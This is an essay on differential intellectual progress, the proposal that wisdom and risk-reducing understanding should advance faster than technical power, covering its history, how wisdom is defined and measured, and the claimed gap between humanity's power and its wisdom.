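# Differential Intellectual Progress: Advancing Wisdom and Philosophy Ahead of Technical Power

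## The proposal and where it came from

Differential intellectual progress is the proposal that people should advance the understanding that reduces risk faster than the knowledge that increases it. More broadly, it holds that philosophical, moral, strategic and institutional understanding should grow faster than technical power, the ability to change the world through science and technology for any purpose. The proposal comes from writing on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence, and much of the discussion is still about AI, but it applies to any field in which people can gain new abilities before anyone knows how to use them well.

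Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the term "differential intellectual progress" into use in 2012. Their paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", was about the possibility of AI improving very rapidly until it far exceeded human intelligence. They defined the term as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", as quoted in Michael Aird's history of the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis. They wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety to outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman systems would be safe.

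Muehlhauser and Salamon were extending differential technological development, an idea the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for instance, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Differential progress* explains that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon found the idea too narrow. They thought a good outcome also depended on solving certain problems in decision theory (how a rational agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone built the first superhuman AI, and a solution to a problem in value theory is not a technology in any ordinary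 sense.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes AI alignment as the attempt to design systems that are themselves motivated to behave safely, or that at least do not pursue goals that work against human flourishing. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects; Bostrom describes existential catastrophe similarly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Lock-in is a state in which a decision or a set of values becomes very hard to reverse. For example, a government might use advanced AI to make its own removal impossible.

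The proposal is urgent because no one could undo extinction or a lock-in. If people could correct every mistake afterwards, they could safely gain understanding later than power, as they often have. AI may also shorten the time available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or months.

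### Two readings of the proposal

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, broadened the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013, revised until 2015). He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that faster technology may do more harm than good, while faster social science is probably good. He expects the humanities and the pure natural sciences to help too, though less for the same effort. His suggestions include liberal-arts education, public forums for big questions, a more cosmopolitan outlook and institutions that let rival groups cooperate. He thinks such changes would benefit people with very different values.

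He guessed that MIRI's direct work on AI did more good per dollar than encouraging people in general to reflect, and he mostly wanted the essay to show how these considerations should affect ordinary choices. For example, someone advising a cousin who is choosing between electrical engineering and a degree in physics and philosophy should favour the second slightly more than before.

Muehlhauser and Salamon sort ideas by whether they lower or raise risk, while Tomasik sorts them largely by kind, separating wisdom from technical power. Both methods give the same answer when a technology is dangerous and the missing understanding concerns its use. The difference is easy to overlook because all three writers were thinking mainly about AI.

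Engineers are now developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which Sandberg regards as a clear case of preparing the protection before the threat arrives. This work reduces a risk, so it satisfies the 2012 definition, but it makes nobody wiser, so someone who only wanted wisdom to gain on technology would have no reason to favour it. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets are meant to make governments wiser by improving their judgement, but it is less clear that they reduce risk. Tomasik puts two question marks after his heading for them because they would also speed up technology indirectly and armies might use them in an arms race.

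People who accept Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition may also disagree about what counts as a "risk," and so want opposite things from it. Tomasik would personally replace the word with "suffering." He opposes some measures that protect humanity from extinction, since he expects survivors to spread suffering into space.

The broader reading is best used as a rough guide to the narrower one. It rests on the generalisation that technology tends to increase danger more than social understanding does, and Tomasik insists that there are many exceptions on both sides. He says that when a particular project's effects can be studied, studying them is far more useful than labelling the project "technology" or "social science". The label matters most for decisions about whole categories, such as how much a government should spend on engineering degrees.

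### How it differs from differential technological development

Aird arranges the related terms as nested sets. Differential technological development is the smallest, and covers technology in the narrow sense of applied science. Differential intellectual progress contains it and adds other kinds of ideas, such as philosophical insights. Differential progress contains both and includes any lasting change that affects risk, including changes mainly in how people act or feel. The invention of democracy was an intellectual development, but Aird considers its adoption in a country where everyone already knows about it better described as a political one. Aird therefore thinks that Tomasik's essay, which discusses tolerance and institutions, is really about differential progress.

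He clarifies that "progress" here means lasting change, for better or worse, and that differential progress is not the same as doing good. Giving out bednets against malaria may be excellent for reasons unconnected with catastrophic risk, while delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives might count as differential progress and still be a mistake.

The concepts nest neatly only if "technology" is defined narrowly, and Bostrom later widened his definition. Bostrom (2009) includes "methods, techniques and institution design principles", and by 2019 he also counted scientific ideas, ideologies and memes. *Nick Bostrom: An Introduction* reproduces a passage that counts language, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of procedure for meetings, as technologies. As the EA Forum entry points out, this broader usage makes differential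 technological development roughly the same as differential progress.

Tomasik's contrast between wisdom and power depends on a narrow sense of "technology" that excludes social institutions. In the wide sense, a well-designed parliament is itself a technology, so it makes no sense to call for parliaments to improve faster than technology does. The wide sense still has some merit, because an ideology can wreck a civilization just as a weapon can.

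In his original paper, Bostrom named peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper as developments outside technology that would be beneficial in almost any scenario. The forum post *Differential technological development* reprints the passage. The later writers developed this idea into a programme.

### A matter of relative rates

All versions of the proposal concern how fast one thing advances relative to another. Sandberg explains why by citing what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, the idea that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. If that is even roughly true, people can't choose which inventions they end up with, but they may still be able to change the order in which they get them. Sandberg's example is that nothing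 obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before long-range sea voyages, and doing so could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

Suppose that researchers will know how to build a very powerful AI system in 20 years, and how to make one safe in 25. For five years, they will be able to build the system but not make it safe. If *C* is the date of the capability and *S* is the date of the safety method, this dangerous interval is *S* − *C*. Work that brings the capability forward by *a* years and the safety method forward by *b* years changes the interval to (*S* − *b*) − (*C* − *a*), or *S* − *C* + *a* − *b*. The interval shrinks only if *b* is greater than *a*.

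Speeding up safety research can achieve this, and so can the very different policy of delaying the capability, which makes *a* negative. Speeding up both by the same amount brings the interval closer without shortening it. The calculation fits Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument better than Tomasik's, because a safety method might have a completion date and wisdom does not, but both arguments depend on relative speed.

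Most writers on the subject prefer speeding up some kinds of progress to slowing down others. *Differential progress*, a set of teaching notes from the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's former research centre on long-term questions, says there are usually better ways to speed things up than to hold them back. Aird tentatively agrees, because people like technology and funding and will resist attempts to restrict them. Slowing down can also backfire. Tomasik warns that if only the more thoughtful developers pause, the less thoughtful ones become more likely to win the race.

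### Hard cases

A definition of this sort is useful only if people can apply it, and several familiar activities are awkward to place.

Tomasik calls general education double-edged because it produces engineers as well as historians and voters. He thinks that education which crosses disciplines and has a philosophical bent does favour wisdom. Dividing school subjects into those that advance wisdom and those that advance technical power would be too crude, however, since he also believes that the hard sciences teach a clarity that dissolves some philosophical confusions, and that nobody can steer technology without understanding it. Aird counts teaching as intellectual progress, even if it adds nothing to what humanity knows, because the average person's knowledge grows.

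Popular science alerts the public and its representatives to coming developments, but it also draws young people into research. Tomasik guesses that popularising mathematics, physics, ecology and palaeontology is good on balance, and that the balance is unclear for computer science, neuroscience and AI. This division is uncertain, because the nuclear chain reaction came out of physics, and contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, list mathematical advances that make algorithms more efficient among the things that increase risk. Popular science probably advances understanding where its audience is mainly citizens, and technical power where it mainly recruits researchers.

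The internet is a kind of technical power, but its overall effect is disputed. It made Wikipedia possible, and Tomasik uses the internet as his example of a technology that spreads wisdom. Sandberg places it, with encryption and human enhancement, among the technologies whose overall value is unsettled or deeply contested. It is the clearest example of why technologies shouldn't be sorted by kind alone, and nobody yet knows whether its effects put it on the side of wisdom or of technical power.

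Faster computer hardware is easier to classify because it increases both power and risk. Tomasik takes the reasons from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Better hardware may bring general AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It favours brute-force methods, whose products are harder to understand. If hardware advances faster than software, one new insight could cause a sudden jump in ability. Better hardware also makes it easier for more groups, including extreme ones, to join a race. Tomasik doubts the point about brute force, since a computer emulation of a human brain would be a brute-force product and might be easier to control than other kinds of AI. He still lists hardware among the technologies that are probably bad to accelerate, and he finds it unclear to what extent further improvements in it would contribute to wisdom.

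The most instructive case is a theorem that helps both AI safety and AI capability. According to an argument on the Alignment Forum, a safe AI system requires knowing both how to build powerful AI and how to make it safe, while a dangerous one requires only the first. An advance that brings powerful AI closer therefore increases risk, at least without matching work on safety, even though a safe system would need the same advance. This argument establishes a presumption, but the earlier calculation shows that it doesn't settle every case. A theorem that saves capability researchers two years and safety researchers four shortens the five-year interval to three. If the savings are reversed, the interval grows to seven. Whether the theorem counts as safety or capability work therefore depends on which it helps more, and the person who proves it may not be able to tell which.

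### Direction against amount

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as the absolute amount of progress. His is the best-known answer to the question of whether it would be simpler to promote all progress, given that classification is this laborious and progress has made people healthier and richer for centuries.

He thinks the ordinary case for progress is correct, and even decisive, for people alive in the next hundred years and perhaps the next five hundred. But better technology improves life mainly for the people who have it at the time, and physical limits mean that growth must eventually level off. Our distant descendants will live after that point whether or not we hurry. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, but the same events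 would then have followed a hundred years early. People also create nearly all the dangers that could permanently alter the future, so faster progress brings these problems forward almost as quickly as the means of solving them. The long run depends on how fast people create such problems compared with how fast they learn to deal with them.

The argument is weakest for dangers that come from outside civilization. An asteroid's arrival doesn't depend on human progress, but a more advanced civilization would have a better chance of deflecting it. Christiano estimated such risks at below 0.01 per cent a year, too low to change his conclusion. One critic replied that even 0.01 per cent a year adds up to roughly 10 per cent over a thousand years. The reply matters only if people will need many centuries to learn to control their own inventions, and it doesn't show that those inventions are less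 dangerous than outside risks.

A more practical doubt is whether anyone can steer progress. An early note by a research funder, also called *Differential technological development*, presumes by default that economic and technological development is good, on the grounds that the ability to predict such effects is "highly limited". Christiano's reasoning shows that the direction of progress would matter greatly if people could change it, but it does not show that they can. The case of the theorem suggests how hard it can be even to know which direction one's work favors.

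Whether the broader proposal is sound depends on several further questions. What is wisdom, and can an institution or a civilization have it as a person can? Has technical power outgrown it? If so, will wisdom catch up simply as time passes, or does it need prosperity? Would more wisdom benefit everyone, or only people whose values it happens to favor? The proposal also assumes that there is progress to accelerate. Does philosophy make progress, and what limits its speed? Has moral argument contributed much to moral progress? The possible means are teaching people to be wiser, improving the decisions of governments and other institutions, slowing technology to leave time for reflection, and using AI to do philosophy and give advice. Even if some of these work, can anyone advance wisdom on purpose, and do so faster than the technical power it is supposed to guide?

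## What wisdom means for a person, an institution and a civilization

The kind of wisdom that matters for differential intellectual progress is the capacity to choose good aims and avoid large errors in pursuing them. Philosophers, psychologists and writers on AI have proposed many other definitions. Most of these writers agree that wise people avoid large errors, but they disagree about whether wisdom also requires good aims. The disagreement matters because people who pursue bad aims skilfully can make technical power more dangerous.

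### Four definitions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defined practical wisdom as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". People who have it deliberate well about the good life in general, not only about health or strength. They also need to know about particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less able to improve anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thought young people can be good mathematicians but lack practical wisdom because knowledge of particular cases comes from experience, which takes time.

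Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher of science at University College London, gave a much broader definition in 1984. In *The Urgent Need for Social Wisdom*, Maxwell (2019) again defines wisdom as the desire, the effort and the capacity to discover and achieve what is of value in life, "for oneself and others". Institutions can have it as well as people. It includes the ability to develop technology when that serves something valuable, so a society that invents a vaccine becomes wiser by this definition. This makes it hard to contrast wisdom with technical power. Maxwell suggests leaving out specialised skills, such as a doctor's, to bring the definition closer to traditional ones.

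In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts launched an essay competition on how AI might automate wisdom and philosophy. His working definition of wisdom was "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". This definition doesn't include desires or values, and it applies to a plan or a computer program as well as to a person. In the entry *Tentatively against making AIs wise*, Delaney objected that it brings to mind generals and logistics experts, who reason carefully towards a chosen objective. Delaney preferred "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". But other people can't check the reasoning behind views formed this way.

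According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, argues that much of wisdom is amortised optimisation, which means applying the results of past data and computation. He distinguishes this from direct optimisation, which means searching through alternatives on the spot. A chess program, for example, uses direct optimisation when it searches through possible moves, and amortised optimisation when it relies on what it learned from millions of earlier games about which moves tend to win. A wise person, on this account, is good at using the stored results of earlier trial, selection and thought. This explains why people associate wisdom with age, tradition and proverbs, and why wise people often can't explain their advice.

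David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, replied that stored results are not enough for wisdom. Someone who keeps to an inherited way of making arrows is acting wisely if they know that many generations have refined it and that a new design would probably be worse, but not if they simply copy every inherited practice out of superstition. Some ideas also survive only because they spread easily, and do nobody any good. Manley preferred the account by another prizewinner, Thane Ruthenis, who defines wisdom as higher-level rules of thumb that people use to predict what would happen if they followed their ordinary ones.

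Manley's objection defeats Laine's account as a definition, though the account may still describe where wise people get much of their material. The account also fits differential intellectual progress poorly, because stored experience is least useful when circumstances change quickly, and the proposal is largely about unfamiliar circumstances. Laine himself expects amortised optimisation to become less important, though not irrelevant, because of the growth and change that AI causes. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) uses his distinction to argue for the opposite forecast, which it calls speculative.

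### Intelligence, rationality, knowledge and good values

Aristotle used "cleverness" to mean the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, which is close to intelligence. He thought practical wisdom required cleverness but differed from it, since cleverness in the service of a bad end is "mere smartness". Rationality, in the sense of choosing effective means to one's ends, differs from wisdom in the same way.

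The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb holds that a person can be wise without being motivated to live well. His example is a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well and gives excellent advice, but only wants to stay in his room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) answers that such a person may be very knowledgeable, but seems too irrational to be wise if he knows how to live well and refuses to try. Whitcomb's view is good enough for someone who only wants advice, but differential intellectual progress also requires the motivation to act wisely, because a civilization that knew how to avoid disaster but didn't care to would be no safer.

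Whitcomb also thinks that if two people understand equally well how to live, the one who knows more about a valuable academic subject is wiser. If he is right, a discovery in physics can add to both wisdom and technical power. Shane Ryan, another philosopher, denies that knowing a little more chemistry makes anyone wiser, and he thinks people in the distant past could have been wise while knowing almost no science. His view separates wisdom from technical knowledge and fits how people use the word when they look for advice. Stephen Grimm offers a compromise that academic knowledge contributes to wisdom when it helps people live well, as ecology might for a town deciding how much to fish.

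Good values are not enough either. Aristotle wrote that someone with good natural dispositions but no practical wisdom is like a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. In his account, virtue makes people aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes them choose the right means.

### How psychologists measure wisdom

Psychological research on wisdom began in the 1980s at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where Paul Baltes and colleagues defined wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct a life. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes their test, the Berlin wisdom paradigm. Researchers give participants a short description of a difficult life problem, such as a friend who has decided to commit suicide, and ask them to think aloud about it. Raters then score the transcript on five criteria:

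- factual knowledge about the problem;
- knowledge of how to deal with it;
- acceptance that people have different values and goals;
- attention to a person's history, culture and circumstances;
- recognition of uncertainty, and skill in managing it.

In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, two raters agreed only moderately well when they scored answers about a friend's unrealizable dream. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as ratings become more consistent, was above 0.60 for each criterion and above 0.70 for all ten ratings together. That is adequate for comparing groups but weak for judging one person. The student raters could not consistently score "spirituality of disengagement", one of the study's Chinese criteria, so the researchers recruited two men in their thirties, whose ratings reached 0.83. Scores may therefore depend partly on how much experience the raters have.

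The Berlin test also does not measure conduct. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, caution that it is not yet clear how well such tests predict what people would do in a difficult situation of their own. People reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it is someone else's. Real problems stir up emotion and make people think about themselves, which may stop them from using the wisdom they have.

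Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, uses wise-reasoning tasks that give less weight to expert knowledge and more to how people think. Participants read about a social dilemma, or a choice between things that are hard to compare, and reflect on what should happen next. Trained raters score their reflections. In *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) lists the qualities of wise reasoning, including intellectual humility, attention to different perspectives and a balance of competing interests for the common good. The tasks don't measure whether participants reach a good decision, and a person can consider every viewpoint and still choose badly. Like the Berlin test, they depend on agreement between raters. Because people reason differently about their own problems and other people's, a single score may be a poor guide to how wise someone usually is.

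Questionnaires are cheaper, but people rate themselves on them, and a humble person may score lower than a vain one. Glück, König and colleagues (2013) compared three questionnaires with the Berlin test in *How to measure wisdom*. They warned that the measures rest on quite different definitions of wisdom, so a researcher's choice among them may strongly influence the results.

Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle some of these disputes. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues, 2020) drew on a survey of scientists to propose a common model. It concluded that the various approaches converge on the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and its main components in the model are balancing viewpoints, humility about what one knows,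 adapting to context and considering several perspectives. The paper doesn't introduce a new test, so it has no reliability figure. A reply to commentators, *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020), clarified what morality means in the model.

The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists are measuring practical wisdom at all. He argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to decide, so experiments alone cannot define it. A rise in wisdom scores after training could still show that people had become humbler and more open to other views, but someone would have to argue that this made them wiser.

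### Wisdom as metacognition

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues explain in more detail what metacognition does. Their main subject is AI, but they start from human wisdom, which they regard as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle. People may be unable to calculate because they have no common scale for the values at stake, can't assign probabilities, or face a situation unlike any they have met.

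People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold and formal procedures. These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible proverbs, but neither includes guidance on when to follow it. People use metacognitive strategies to find the information that object-level strategies need, choose between those that conflict, and check that the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history. She asks him, considers whether his knowledge fits this unusual case, and defers to him.

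Wisdom in this sense depends on both how people reach a decision and whether the decision is good. Aristotle similarly held that someone who reaches the right conclusion through a false premise has not deliberated well. Johnson and colleagues argue that if developers reward an AI system only for its answers, it may learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely.

They accept that wisdom is more than metacognition, since most models of it also include concern for others. They suggest the two may often go together, because people who deal with each other repeatedly, or who care about their reputations, may do best for themselves by serving the common good. The suggestion is less convincing when applied to people powerful enough to ignore what others think of them.

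### A plan that forgets its aim

Cotton-Barratt's typical example of something smart but not wise is a plan in which each step follows well from the one before, but the planners lose sight of the aim and end up working against it. Suppose a hospital wants to treat patients sooner, so it measures waiting times and rewards departments for short queues. The departments then turn away the sickest patients because they take longest to treat.

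The plan is unwise by Aristotle's, Maxwell's and Cotton-Barratt's definitions. It is harder to call unwise on Laine's account, since the managers may have copied every step from hospitals where it worked. They lacked the final check that Johnson and colleagues describe, which would have made them ask whether the result still made sense. Their values were good throughout, so better values would not have helped. A small oddity of Cotton-Barratt's definition is that it covers only large-scale errors, so the same mistake in planning a dinner party would not count as a failure of wisdom.

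### A prudent adviser to a cruel ruler

Suppose a cruel ruler has an adviser who foresees revolts, talks him out of wars he would lose and keeps him in power for forty years. Whitcomb thinks a deeply evil person could be wise, so he would have no reason to deny that the adviser is wise. Laine could agree that the adviser is wise, because he treats wisdom as a mental ability that doesn't imply goodness. Cotton-Barratt's definition leaves the question open, because it doesn't specify whose aims determine what counts as an error. The adviser might also do well on the Berlin test, since he understands people's circumstances and prepares for uncertainty.

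Aristotle would call the adviser clever but not wise. He wrote that a clever bad man may calculate correctly and achieve his aim, but that the result is "a great evil". He thought that wickedness deceives people about which ends are worth pursuing, and that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Maxwell's definition also excludes the adviser, because he achieves nothing of value for the ruler's subjects. Aristotle and Maxwell would both judge him differently if he stayed at court to prevent worse cruelty and succeeded.

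Differential intellectual progress needs Aristotle's answer, that wisdom requires good aims. If wisdom included skill in the service of any aim, making people wiser could help tyrannies last, and might even help bring about a lock-in. But on Aristotle's view, no one can tell whether wisdom has increased without first judging which aims are good, and people disagree about that.

### Wise people in a foolish institution

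Maxwell retells a story by Stanisław Lem in which a community of people sends two spies, disguised as robots, into an enemy community of robots. The spies discover that every robot is a person in disguise, too afraid of execution to admit it. The members each know that they are people, but they treat one another as robots, and in that sense the society believes it is made up of robots. A committee can behave the same way if every member privately doubts a project, hears no doubts from the others, and votes for it.

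Maxwell concludes that a society of wise individuals is not the same as a wise society. For him, social wisdom is a matter of how people typically interact: what they know and expect of one another, and how well they can act together. He doesn't claim that institutions exist apart from people. He considers the objection that wise individuals would soon reform a foolish society, and replies that they would still have a lot of work to do on prisons, laws, electoral systems and newspapers. Lem's story suggests the stronger reply that reform might never begin. The first person to take off the disguise risks death, so even wise people may see no safe way to start.

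Aristotle's account is less helpful for institutions, because he looked for a city's wisdom in the people who govern it. He regarded political and practical wisdom as the same state of mind and gave the statesman Pericles as an example. Cotton-Barratt's definition applies easily to institutions because they make plans, and Laine's does because laws and customs preserve the results of earlier trials. The psychological tests score what one person says. In a study of 244 people that Maxwell describes, Ursula Staudinger and Baltes found that participants reached wiser answers after discussing a problem with someone they knew, or even imagining what others would say. The study shows that other people can help a person be wise, but it does not measure the wisdom of a group.

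Calling a civilization wise could mean at least four things: that it has moral insight, that it has foresight, that it can coordinate, or that it can notice and correct its own mistakes. Several of Maxwell's examples suggest that a society can have one of these without the others.

Coordination, for instance, requires very little understanding. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer programs that played 200-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The winner, one of the simplest programs entered, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod concluded that cooperation can emerge among egoists if they are likely to meet again, and he thought his framework applied to nations and even bacteria. As Maxwell points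 out, criminals and companies that fix prices cooperate too, so coordination doesn't guarantee moral insight.

People can foresee a problem without coordinating to prevent it. Doctors have long known that misusing antibiotics makes bacteria resistant to them, and the misuse continues. A crowd can also judge accurately without discussion. The average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox is usually closer than almost any single guess. Maxwell dismisses this as statistics, not wisdom.

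Maxwell's example of a community dealing well with wrongdoing comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived with a small group of hunter-gatherers in central Africa. The group condemned a young thief to live alone in the forest, which meant almost certain death. The next day he quietly came back, and everyone seemed to have forgotten the matter. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people who know each other well can draw back from a harsh decision. Maxwell thinks this kind of wisdom is much harder for a large society of strangers.

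In a single person these abilities are closely connected, because whoever foresees a danger also decides what to do about it. Aristotle thought that anyone with practical wisdom would have all the virtues. In a civilization, different groups do this work, so scientists may foresee a danger and moralists may object to it while the legislature does nothing. The word "wisdom" is still useful for the combination, as "health" is for a body whose organs all work. But a doctor tests the heart and the kidneys separately, and anyone who claims that a civilization is becoming wiser should likewise specify which abilities are improving.

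One ability also cannot always replace another. Self-correction can make up for poor foresight only when mistakes are reversible, which rules out mistakes that lead to extinction or lock-in.

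## The argument that technological power has outgrown wisdom

A civilization that can make irreversible mistakes has to understand its power before using it. Many supporters of differential intellectual progress think that humanity doesn't, and that it is falling further behind. The wisdom gap is this claimed shortfall in moral, strategic and institutional understanding. The argument based on it has four premises and a conclusion:

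1. Technology now allows people to make mistakes that no one can reverse.
2. Moral, strategic and institutional understanding has not grown to match.
3. Whether people avoid such mistakes depends on that understanding.
4. AI is widening the gap.
5. Closing the gap therefore deserves priority.

The gap between technological power and wisdom could be dangerous even if AI did nothing to widen it, so the argument depends mostly on its first three premises. Critics mainly dispute the claim that outcomes depend on understanding, because people often do dangerous things that they understand well.

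### A century of warnings

*Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, was a reply to *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1924), a hopeful talk that the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had given in Cambridge. Russell feared that science would strengthen ruling groups instead of making people happy. Science helps the powerful achieve their purposes, which is good if those purposes are good, but he thought that in his day they were mostly bad. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. People have likewise inherited instincts for power and rivalry, which industry has made far more destructive.

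In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn described a "cultural lag" between new technology and the laws and customs that adapt to it. American factories had filled with dangerous machines by about 1870, for example, but most states didn't require employers to compensate injured workers until after 1910. Ogburn thought society usually adapted in the end. Later writers were more worried because they had in mind dangers that might not leave time to adapt.

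In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people's power to affect the distant future now far exceeded their ability to foresee it, and that they should therefore give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise.

In *Laudato Si'* (2015), a letter on the environment, Pope Francis thought that responsibility, values and conscience had not developed alongside technology. He doubted that people could easily limit technology's power once they had separated it from ethics. Borrowing a phrase from the theologian Romano Guardini, he wrote that people have "not been trained to use power well" (reprinted in Crux, *Laudato Si' Chapter Three*, 2015). In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to existential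 risk. He thinks humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period with the first atomic test in 1945, and that its wisdom has grown only haltingly since.

A complaint that people have repeated for a hundred years is weak evidence by itself, since every generation may feel unable to keep up with events. Russell thought science threatened to destroy civilization, and that the only solid hope was for one group, perhaps the United States, to dominate the world and gradually form a world government. Civilization has not been destroyed, and no world government has formed. But he was right that the means of destruction would grow, since the first atomic bomb was built twenty-one years after he wrote.

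### Three statements from 2026

*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values that the AI company Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to have. In it, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and closer attention to whether the interests of AI systems matter morally. Anthropic calls its work a bet that it is better to take part in AI development than to abstain. It also acknowledges that competition, limited time and resources, and scientific immaturity shape what it does. Of these constraints, only scientific immaturity is clearly a lack of understanding.

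In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI published on 26 January, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents the essay as a warning of damage to civilization unless people act quickly and intelligently. Amodei still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

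Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the industrial revolution. Catholic News Service's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that technology can serve growth, justice and fraternity if people combine it with "a wise perspective". He wants regulation but doesn't think it is enough, and he repeats Francis's question about who holds technological power and how they use it. Leo also apologises for the Church's delay in condemning slavery, noting that eighteen centuries passed before anyone explicitly recognised how incompatible it was with Christian teaching. Moral understanding that grows this slowly would not keep up with a technology that changes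 every few months.

These three judgements are not independent. Anthropic thanks Amodei and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, for comments on the constitution, and according to Wikipedia, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, attended the presentation of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Anthropic also makes money from the technology it warns about. Quartz, a business news site, described Amodei as speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". This financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the company's own statements, though people inside an industry may also see its dangers early.

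### Mistakes that no one can undo

The claim that technology allows irreversible mistakes depends heavily on inventions that don't fully exist yet. Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. He puts the risk from AI at about one in ten and from engineered diseases at about one in thirty, but from nuclear war at only about one in a thousand, since even a terrible war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. These are one philosopher's judgements, and other people who have studied the same dangers give much lower estimates.

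Someone who accepts the nuclear figure but doubts the other two should think that irreversible mistakes are possible, though unlikely. That may still justify a lot of caution, because the loss would be so large, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim that humanity already has far more power than it can handle wisely.

### What it means for wisdom to lag

The claim that wisdom lags behind power can't be a numerical comparison, because the two have no common unit. A government can measure the explosive yield of its weapons, for example, but it can't subtract its wisdom from that figure.

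The claim that technological power has outgrown wisdom could mean that wisdom grows more slowly than power. Showing this would require a reliable index of both over a long period. Psychologists' tests of wisdom are recent and score only individuals, so no one has such an index of a civilization's wisdom.

Ogburn's cultural lag is easier to measure because it is a delay in years, like the time between an AI capability and its safety method. It works well for a particular technology if people agree on what counts as adapting to it, but there is no date at which wisdom as a whole could be said to have caught up.

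The claim that technological power has outgrown wisdom is most defensible if it means that humanity's wisdom is inadequate for its power. Wisdom and power have no common unit, but neither do a driver's skill and a car's speed, and a learner in a racing car is still plainly not skilled enough. The evidence is how often such drivers crash. Similarly, wisdom lags behind power if people make large errors too often, given what their technology can do.

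Suppose a civilization faces 100 dangerous decisions in a century and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, causing two disasters. In the next century it gets only 1 per cent wrong, but it has to make 300 such decisions because of new technology, so it suffers three disasters. It is in more danger although its judgement is twice as good. The gap between power and wisdom can therefore widen during a period of moral progress. It can also shrink without anyone becoming wiser, if people find safer technologies and face fewer dangerous decisions.

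### Smallpox, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons

If inadequate wisdom leads to large errors, the record since 1945 is encouraging in some ways. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against it during the Cold War, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated.

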